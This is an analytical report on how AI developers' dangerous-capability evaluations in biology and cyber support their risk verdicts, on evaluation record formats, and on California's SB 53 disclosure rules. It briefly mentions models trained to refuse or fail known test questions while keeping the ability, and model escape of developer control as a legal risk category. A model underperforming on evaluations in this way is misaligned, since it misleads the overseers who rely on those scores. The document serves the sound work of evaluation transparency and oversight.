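After testing a model, a developer has to decide whether the scores mean that the model is dangerous. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, built a website called AI Safety Claims Analysis that compared the results OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published with the conclusions they drew. He thought the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Many of the scores looked high, and the companies rarely explained why those scores were reassuring.

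### High scores and reassuring verdicts

OpenAI's report on o3 gave results for four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of them, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation. OpenAI still judged o3 to be below its High threshold, at which a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It said its models were "on the cusp" of that threshold, so it must have had some idea where the threshold lay, but readers could not find out what score would have crossed it.

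Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended red-teaming but did not describe it, and it reported no human scores. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it did not state what result would have changed its verdict. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company believed the model was weaker than a human expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

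Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside the more capable Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help with biological weapons, so it added stronger safeguards to that model. It judged Sonnet 4 to be below its "thresholds of concern". The report mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant, and Stein-Perlman considered two of them absurdly high. Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is a weak argument because both models could be above the threshold.

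He found similar gaps in the cyber evaluations. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional capture-the-flag challenges, although its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them without internet access. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 generally did better on three simulated networks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two of them, but it gave no scores.

Low scores can also lead to a bad verdict. Meta concluded from a set of security tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Other researchers then let models reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one of those tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman also cites the RE-Bench scores that changed with the method. He admits he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison.

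### Objections, including his own

An unexplained verdict may still be correct. Most of these tests use short, self-contained tasks, while making a weapon takes weeks of work in which mistakes accumulate. A developer could reasonably believe that a model that beats experts on such tests would still be of little use to a novice. In that case a very high threshold makes sense, but the developer should explain this reasoning openly.

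Stein-Perlman himself did not expect evaluation results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or on their decisions about training and release, and he saw little sign that governments would use them. His doubts came partly from companies' safety frameworks, which he found weak, or at least vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, note that new legislation increasingly relies on these documents to hold companies to account. A vague threshold therefore weakens the law as well as the company's own policy.

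Later events only partly support his doubt. The tests of Opus 4 did change its safeguards. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. However, OpenAI had tightened those standards after the Hugging Face incident, and it describes the new requirements mainly in terms of aligned behaviour, monitoring and containment. This is evidence that an accident can delay a release, but it is weaker evidence about whether a high biology score would.

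### When safeguards carry the safety case

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards would stop people from misusing that ability. Companies relied on the first argument until spring 2025. Within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons.

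This change makes it less important to settle doubts about a test. Such doubts weaken a company's claim that its model can't help a novice, but a company that assumes the model can help doesn't have to resolve them. It does have to show that its safeguards work. In that case, an index of capability scores leaves out the important evidence, which concerns classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous answers) and the security that keeps thieves from copying the model.

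Stein-Perlman reviewed that evidence too. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their classifiers, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI reported that its model answered almost no harmful requests, yet the model answered direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. He acknowledged that xAI might have kept its safeguards narrow on purpose. He was more sceptical of the companies' security claims, and thought their claims of protection against hacker groups were dubious.

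Once the argument for a model's safety rests on safeguards, a company can classify the model as dangerous without proof that it is. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold, but it conservatively treats its recent models as if they do. A compiler who recorded "CB-1: yes" as a finding would overstate what the company knows.

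OpenAI builds some precaution into its scoring. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology product for approved organisations. It has the same weights (the numbers set during training) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. On a test of dangerous biological knowledge, it scored 78.3%, just under OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for a High classification. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training can hide a model's capabilities, and the score rose to 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High classification.

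The adjusted figure is probably too high, because the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong, but the unadjusted figure is a worse guide to ability. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on the same test and scored only 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. An index of unadjusted scores would show a 15-point gap in biological knowledge between two products with the same weights.

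### Five biological verdicts from mid-2026

Five of the models in the AI Safety Index had biology tests, and each developer reported its conclusion differently. The table pairs these verdicts with the attackers described in the companies' policies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* collected those descriptions in April 2026.

| Model | Verdict | What the verdict refers to | Attackers described in the policy |
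|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not over CB-2 | Help with novel weapons | Moderately resourced teams backed by experts |
| GPT-5.5 | High | Help with known threats | Novices with a basic relevant technical background |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the alert threshold | An early warning, set below the capability threshold | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Muse Spark | High before mitigations | Risk without safeguards | Several, from small low-skilled cells to well-resourced expert groups |
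| Grok 4.1 | No tier | – | None |

Two equally capable models could receive the two verdicts in the second column, because OpenAI's label is about novices and Anthropic's is about teams with expert help. So GPT-5.5 may not be more dangerous than Opus 4.7, although the column makes it look that way. CB-1 is a much closer match for OpenAI's High threshold. A compiler should line up thresholds that assume similar attackers, even if this leaves some cells empty.

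Some of the descriptions are too vague to compare. Google DeepMind's phrase concerns resources, so it could cover an expert with little money as well as a novice with some. The coding company Magic is far more specific about cyber attack, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. These details also affect how the developer should test. An attacker with that budget could run a model a hundred times on one problem, so pass@100 might be the right measure, while pass@5 would suit somebody with little time or money.

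Real misusers may not fit the assumed profile either. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. A verdict about novices would be weak evidence of how much help these scientists could get.

The thresholds also refer to different amounts of harm. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.7, CB-2 required weapons that could cause catastrophic damage beyond past events such as COVID-19. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, gives the CB-1 standard as "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and includes no number. OpenAI's framework counts thousands of deaths as severe. An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but fall far short of the damage required for CB-2.

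Companies also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI uses fixed scores, at least as indications, while Google DeepMind looks at how far a model gets through bottleneck stages. Anthropic often compares a new model with its earlier models. It decided that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, was below CB-2 because more capable Claude models were too. Anthropic gave Haiku only automated tests in this area, with no human experts or participants.

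That saves a lot of work on a small model, and the conclusion is probably right. But if Anthropic has misjudged the larger models, the mistake carries over to the smaller ones. General ability is also an imperfect guide to particular skills. On one part of an RNA sequence test, Haiku 5.5 did better than two of the larger models, though it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

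The degree of precaution also varies. Google DeepMind sets its alert threshold low enough to warn of a dangerous model before one arrives, so a model that reaches it may still be below the capability threshold. Meta's "high" rating describes Muse Spark before safeguards, so it can't be compared with a verdict on a product that has them. An index should therefore list risk before and after safeguards in separate columns. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 has an entry for each. It treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and rates the remaining catastrophic risk as "low but not negligible".

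### A threshold that changed its wording

For CB-2, Anthropic again has to make the first kind of safety argument, that a model lacks the ability. This is becoming harder. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes with weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

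Anthropic then reworded the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new text requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to its policy.

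The wording may have affected the verdict on Claude Mythos 5. In a copy of its report *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such help sounds close to the old threshold, but replacing a strong team's best specialist is a much higher bar. An index that recorded "not CB-2" for both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 would hide the change, so it needs the policy version beside each verdict.

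### Newer verdicts in biology and cyber

Anthropic reached the same two verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. It treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judges it to be below CB-2. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's automated tests, so the second verdict depended heavily on experts who tried to get useful help from the model. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research after reading only the abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the field didn't notice.

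Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have the same two verdicts, but Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 wider biology safeguards, including limits on research that could be used for harm as well as good. A model's safeguards therefore can't be reliably inferred from its tier alone.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outsiders, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the red-teaming, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons, so one or two different opinions could plausibly change the result. In the RNA test, people had two to three hours, while the model could use a million tokens, which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They also object that Anthropic asked a third party to check its verdict on autonomy but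 not its chemical and biological verdict.

OpenAI has begun to make it easier to follow how test results lead to a risk verdict, but gaps remain. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, separates the biology tests used to assess High from those used to assess Critical and from tests that are only informative. In one test, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory without further guidance. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for a worrying result on this test, in a passage quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

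OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the highest level in its framework, for cyber capabilities. It gives GPT-Rosalind-6, a product for biologists, the same classification because the two share weights. The label therefore describes what the underlying model may be able to do rather than how a typical customer will use it.

Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's cyber tier. The tests under its policy cover chemical and biological weapons, AI research and misalignment, but the published summaries give no cyber tier. Yet the company kept its first Mythos model from general release because of cyber risk. A table of official cyber tiers would show "Critical" for GPT-6 Astra and a blank for Mythos, so readers might conclude that only OpenAI had found a serious danger. Listing each model's release restrictions as well would correct that impression.

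The policies also describe different cyber attackers. OpenAI's mentions professional hackers, Google DeepMind's mentions well-resourced state actors, and Meta's describes work that would take teams of human experts a month or more. Even if all the companies used the word "critical", it would not mean the same level of ability.

One of Anthropic's newer verdicts includes the kind of explicit threshold that Stein-Perlman wanted. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test built from real engineering problems, and Anthropic expects a model that could replace its research staff to reach 85%. Readers can see how far the model is from that threshold, even if they dispute where it was set. Anthropic's published reasons for putting Opus 5.5 below CB-2 include no comparable number.

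### Whether scores predict help in a laboratory

Biology verdicts usually rest on the assumption that a model with high scores would help a person do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, so the trial also bears on the verdicts that Stein-Perlman criticised.

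Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

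Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the gap in cell culture was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 recorded steps.

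Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined evidence from all five tasks. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered in advance. A ratio above 1 in the table means more success with AI.

| Measure | Success with AI relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
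| Core sequence, estimated from all tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical single task, estimated from all tasks | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

A compiler who copied only the first row would report that AI made novices perform slightly worse, while copying only the last row would give a 40% improvement. All three intervals are consistent with both no effect and a doubling of success. The trial makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, but it can't distinguish a modest effect from none.

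The trial was also less sensitive than planned. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. The actual success rates were low, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

Studies done at a computer give different results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes an experiment in which novices with models of the same generation were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. Test scores may predict quite well how much a model helps people answer questions, but still exaggerate how much it helps them do laboratory work. In the laboratory study, both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model,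 perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

The trial gives some support to OpenAI's verdict on o3, which matched experts on tests without clearly helping novices finish the work. But OpenAI did not have this evidence at the time. Anthropic's caution about Opus 4 was also reasonable, since the trial's intervals include a worrying effect.

The study was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had an equipped laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks and kept them separate, whereas a real novice would have to obtain the materials and join all the steps together. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for advice. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models, although participants who used them more were not clearly better at cell culture.

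The models' age is a bigger limitation for current verdicts. GPT-5 arrived only partway through the trial, and participants never had access to anything like Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The models of mid-2025 often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises a later SecureBio and RAND analysis of the transcripts, which found that incorrect advice was frequent and that a lack of hands-on skill was probably not the only obstacle.

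If bad advice was part of the problem, better models could help novices more even if the novices were no more skilled. There are signs of improvement in related work, such as OpenAI's test of genomic data analysis, where GPT-Rosalind-6 succeeded on 37.7% of first attempts, up from 16.7% for its predecessor. That test doesn't measure how much a model helps a novice. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, so researchers may struggle to repeat it for each new model. Until someone repeats it with a current model, a developer can't use the 2025 result to show that the model is safe.

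## Common record formats and disclosure laws

The Future of Life Institute's staff filled in their table by reading model reports. Software could do much of this work if every result came in the same format. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gathers published results for AI evaluations of all kinds, matches those for the same model and test, and flags missing details. Such a tool depends on what developers publish. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but doesn't prescribe a format for the results.

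### How Evaluation Cards builds a record

The results come from a shared store called Every Eval Ever. Both projects belong to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions. The paper *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a record format with five parts: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores, and optionally the model's answers to individual questions. Converters translate the output of three common evaluation programs, and contributors add results from papers and leaderboards. By May 2026, the store held more than 200,000 results.

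Few of the fields are required. A stricter format would have excluded many existing results, so Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records and leave unknown settings blank instead of assuming a default. They also keep conflicting results. For example, the store includes scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the older model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The scores differ because the testers used different evaluation software, and readers can see this in the store.

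Evaluation Cards adds basic facts about each model and benchmark descriptions that a language model writes from papers and online catalogues. It then splits each record into individual results. For example, one record for GPT-4o contains five benchmark scores and their average. The tool labels the average as a summary and leaves it out of its rankings.

Matching model names is harder because one source may write "gpt-4" where others write "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". The tool first looks for the exact name in a list of known variants. If that fails, it ignores capitals and punctuation, and then tries removing a few known endings. If there is still no match, it keeps the original spelling and marks the name for a person to review. For pass@k scores, the tool stores *k* as a separate number so that a pass@12 result isn't recorded as a plain percentage.

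Reuel and colleagues checked the matching on samples of 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names. The tool was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. None of these percentages is possible with 200 names, so they presumably left some out. If the three kinds of error were independent, all three names would be right for about 66% of results. The true share may be higher, because common names probably cause fewer errors than rare ones. It may be lower on new data, because the researchers had refined the matching rules on the same collection.

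Benchmark names are the weakest point, especially for dangerous-capability tests. If two companies' results are both listed under "Virology Capabilities Test", the name doesn't show which answer form each company used. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can merge two different tests, which creates false disagreements, or split one test in two, which hides that several organisations ran it.

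### What the tool found, and what its blanks mean

In June 2026, the collection had 101,955 results reported by 30 organisations for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The tool assesses them in four ways.

| Signal | How the tool works it out | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result if the temperature (a setting for randomness) or maximum output length is missing; agent tasks also need the scaffold, plan and limits | 96.5% of results lack at least one of these |
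| Completeness | Averages how fully a benchmark's 28 fields are filled in | The median benchmark scores 10.7% |
| Provenance | Records whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs have only one reporting party |
| Comparability | Flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric that differ by more than 5% of the scale | 94 of 181 groups with several organisations differ by more than this |

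The median completeness score is low mostly because the tool has automatically written descriptions for only 211 of its 635 benchmarks. These descriptions supply many of the 28 fields, and a score of 10.7% means that only three are filled. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description score 93% and the rest score 11%. Benchmarks that lack a description in the tool may have been documented well elsewhere by their creators.

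The reproducibility figure may have a similar weakness. For the 180 pairs of models and benchmarks with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the required settings on average and the developers' records contained none. Some developers surely left the settings out, but a leaderboard may also have copied a score from a model report without the settings printed beside it. A missing setting therefore doesn't prove that the developer withheld it, just as "Not Mentioned" in the AI Safety Index doesn't prove that a company ran no test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the EvalEval Coalition's guide to the tool, goes too far in describing every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made".

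Some of the disagreements between organisations are real and large. Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with results from 84.7% to 98.9%. Others may be matching errors. The tool lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on one test, but that name covers models of several sizes. The 5% threshold also does not allow for chance. If two testers each ran a model ten times on a simulated network, a difference of one successful run would trigger the flag.

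Reuel and colleagues don't report how much of the collection concerns dangerous capabilities, and the share can't be calculated from their categories. The closest of the 18 categories, "safety", includes tests for toxic language as well as cyber attack. A language model assigned the categories using only the benchmarks' names. It put CyberGym under agent tasks and Cybench under software engineering, and the researchers later added "safety" to both. Only 0.8% of the safety results come from developers alone, whereas developers produced nearly all the results in the AI Safety Index's table of tests. The collection therefore probably contains few of the dangerous-capability results in model reports.

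According to the EvalEval Coalition, the tool's summary view shows the median when a model has several results on one benchmark. Google DeepMind's two RE-Bench scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.15 and 0.72, would appear as about 0.44, a score that neither method produced. Showing the median suits ordinary benchmarks better than tests of dangerous capabilities, for which the highest well-documented score is usually more informative because a low one may only reflect weak elicitation. Readers can see the separate results in the researcher view.

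Evaluation Cards doesn't judge whether a score is acceptable, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction, and it assigns no grades. Reuel and colleagues still worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, although the score measures only documentation.

### Entering a cyber score in the record

LLM Stats (2026), a leaderboard site that Evaluation Cards uses as a source, lists a CyberGym score of 0.831 for Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows this result in the shared format, filled in using only the site's benchmark summary and *CyberGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark.

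| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who reported the score | Anthropic (first party), collected by LLM Stats |
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Checkpoint | Blank |
| Safeguards | No field of their own; could go under "additional details" |
| Benchmark | CyberGym, 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects |
| Benchmark setting | Blank |
| Metric | Share of flaws reproduced, from 0 to 1, higher is more capable |
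| Score | 0.831 |
| Attempts per task | Blank |
| Uncertainty | Blank |
| Temperature and maximum output length | Blank |
| Scaffold, plan and limits | Blank |
| Human baseline | Blank; belongs in the benchmark's description |
| Risk threshold | No field |

Anthropic's report may contain several of these missing details, but someone would have to find and add them. The benchmark setting matters because CyberGym testers can vary how much information the model receives. In the main version, the model gets a description of the flaw and the program's code, so giving it more information would make the test easier.

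LLM Stats lists GPT-5.5 close behind at 0.818. With 1,507 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the 1.3-point gap could be due to chance. The scaffold could matter more, since Claude Opus 4.6's CyberGym score rose by about five times that gap, probably because of new harness settings. The models' developers reported all seven scores on the leaderboard, and the site lists none as verified.

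The tool would flag this record for missing all five settings it requires for agent tasks. Supplying those five would clear the flag, even if the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards were still blank. A record can store the number of attempts as *k*, but the reproducibility check doesn't require it. For dangerous-capability results, a compiler should add both the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards to the check.

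### A form for developers to fill in

The similarly named *EvalCards*, short for Evaluation Disclosure Cards, is a separate proposal from November 2025. Evaluation Cards reconstructs records from public information, while an EvalCard is a short form that the developer fills in. It lists the languages and types of input tested, then gives each ability its own row with the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method. Separate sections cover safety tests and risk assessments by outsiders. Under the proposal, developers would also explain how readers can challenge a claim and which team will respond.

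A developer knows which settings it used, so a completed form would avoid most of the matching and guessing, but somebody has to complete it. *EvalCards* fills in its own examples for three models. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, has 11 ability scores, but six of them lack a metric. Its sections on safety and outside assessments are empty. The card for OLMo 2, another small model, has one safety score without a metric.

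The form also suits question sets better than agent evaluations. A developer entering Mythos Preview's CyberGym result would have to choose between the columns "zero-shot" (no worked examples in the prompt) and "alternative prompting", and the form has no columns for the scaffold, token budget or number of attempts. The developer could put these details in the footnotes, where software would have trouble finding them.

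Reuel and colleagues argue that forms like this ask developers to repeat work they have already done for their model reports, and that developers have not widely adopted such documentation in the past. Their own approach requires less work from developers but can't include information missing from the public record. The two could work together if a developer's form could be exported to the shared store.

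The AI platform Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026, the same month that Every Eval Ever launched. According to the EvalEval Coalition, anyone who has tested a model can submit a record in the shared format so that the score appears on the model's page, with a link to the full details. This is most useful for models that people can download from Hugging Face, which do not include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

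### What California requires

The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (see the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

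The table lists the main reporting duties in California's SB 53, taken from the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| What the developer must report | Which developers | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its safety framework | Large | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days, with reasons | Public |
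| Basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses | All | At or before release | Public |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large | At or before release | Public, with redactions |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
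| Critical safety incidents | All | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Authorities; anonymised annual report to the legislature and governor from 2027 |

The third duty matters most for an index. Large developers must publish summaries of their "assessments of catastrophic risks", "the results of those assessments" and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". They must also summarise any other steps they took to follow their framework for the model. A system card that contains this information satisfies this duty. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only the basic facts, which include no test results.

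The fourth duty produces confidential quarterly summaries. Companies can use a powerful model internally for months before they release it, and the summaries are supposed to tell the state about the risks during that time. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements. Journalists and researchers can't request the summaries under the state's public records law either, so an index will contain nothing from them unless a company chooses to publish the same information.

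The law's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what a company has to summarise. It covers only the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaping its developer's control. Cyber attacks count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so tests of how much a model helps a human hacker could fall outside the definition. Mass persuasion isn't on the list. A company may still report tests in either area, but it has little reason to under this law.

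New York also has its own law, the RAISE Act. *EvalCards* notes that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and recommends that its own form include space for this evidence. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how companies can meet such duties.

### Why summaries of results aren't comparable

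The duties in California's law, as AGORA reproduces them, do not name a test, set a number of attempts or fix a scoring rule. Each company defines its own thresholds and summarises whatever assessments its framework calls for. Yet in the law's opening findings, lawmakers wrote that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was needed because some developers' voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient.

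Two companies could each comply with the law by reporting that their model solved 96% of a set of cyber challenges, even if one meant pass@1 and the other pass@12. A third could report only that its model was below the company's threshold for cyber risk. That probably also counts as a summary of a result, since the law doesn't define "summary" or require a score.

The rules on redaction would help a compiler more. A company may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This would let a compiler distinguish a redacted detail from one the company never reported. However, leaving the number of attempts out of a summary isn't redaction, so the company wouldn't have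 to explain the omission.

Under the 30-day rule for frameworks, a company that materially rewords a capability threshold has to publish the new version and justify the change. Anyone compiling an index can then record which wording applied to each verdict, which would have helped with Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Outsiders will find it hard to show that a vague summary is misleading. The penalties are also small. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

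### Whether to standardise the tests now

There is a good case against writing particular tests into law, because tests can quickly become too easy. When researchers introduced *CyberGym*, the best combinations of agent and model solved about 20% of its tasks, and Mythos Preview's score is more than four times as high. If a legislature had required Cybench in 2025, it would now be collecting scores near 100%.

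Lawmakers could also pick a poor version of a test. A rule based on OpenAI's early choice for the Virology Capabilities Test would have kept companies using the version on which o3 and o1 looked equally capable. Companies would also know in advance which questions counted, and could train their models to refuse or fail those questions without removing the underlying ability.

Reuel and colleagues warn that their common record format reflects particular choices about what counts as a complete evaluation, and that a popular format could crowd out better ones. *EvalCards* says that reporting rules shouldn't force developers to run tests they can't afford.

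These objections are much weaker against a rule about what to disclose, because a company can choose any test and still state the model version, safeguards, scaffold, number of attempts, budget and scoring rule. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, takes this approach. The same fields would have been as useful for Cybench in 2025 as they are for CyberGym now.

The list of fields will need to change, so a law could require companies to use a current recognised format and leave the details, including the list, to a standards body. Batzner and colleagues add fields in new versions of their format without rewriting old records. When Evaluation Cards changes the meaning of a field, it supports the old and new versions for at least 90 days.

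SB 53 already requires large developers to describe in their frameworks their approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body adopted a common record, these developers would have to address it in their frameworks. They could still decline to use it, because under the law developers are "encouraged, but not required" to follow best practices in their disclosures.

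Even with complete records, results from two companies' private tests wouldn't be comparable unless someone ran the same test on both companies' models. Companies could agree to run one shared test alongside their own and replace the shared test when it saturates. If they ran both the old and new shared tests on one generation of models, whoever compiles the index could link the two sets of scores.
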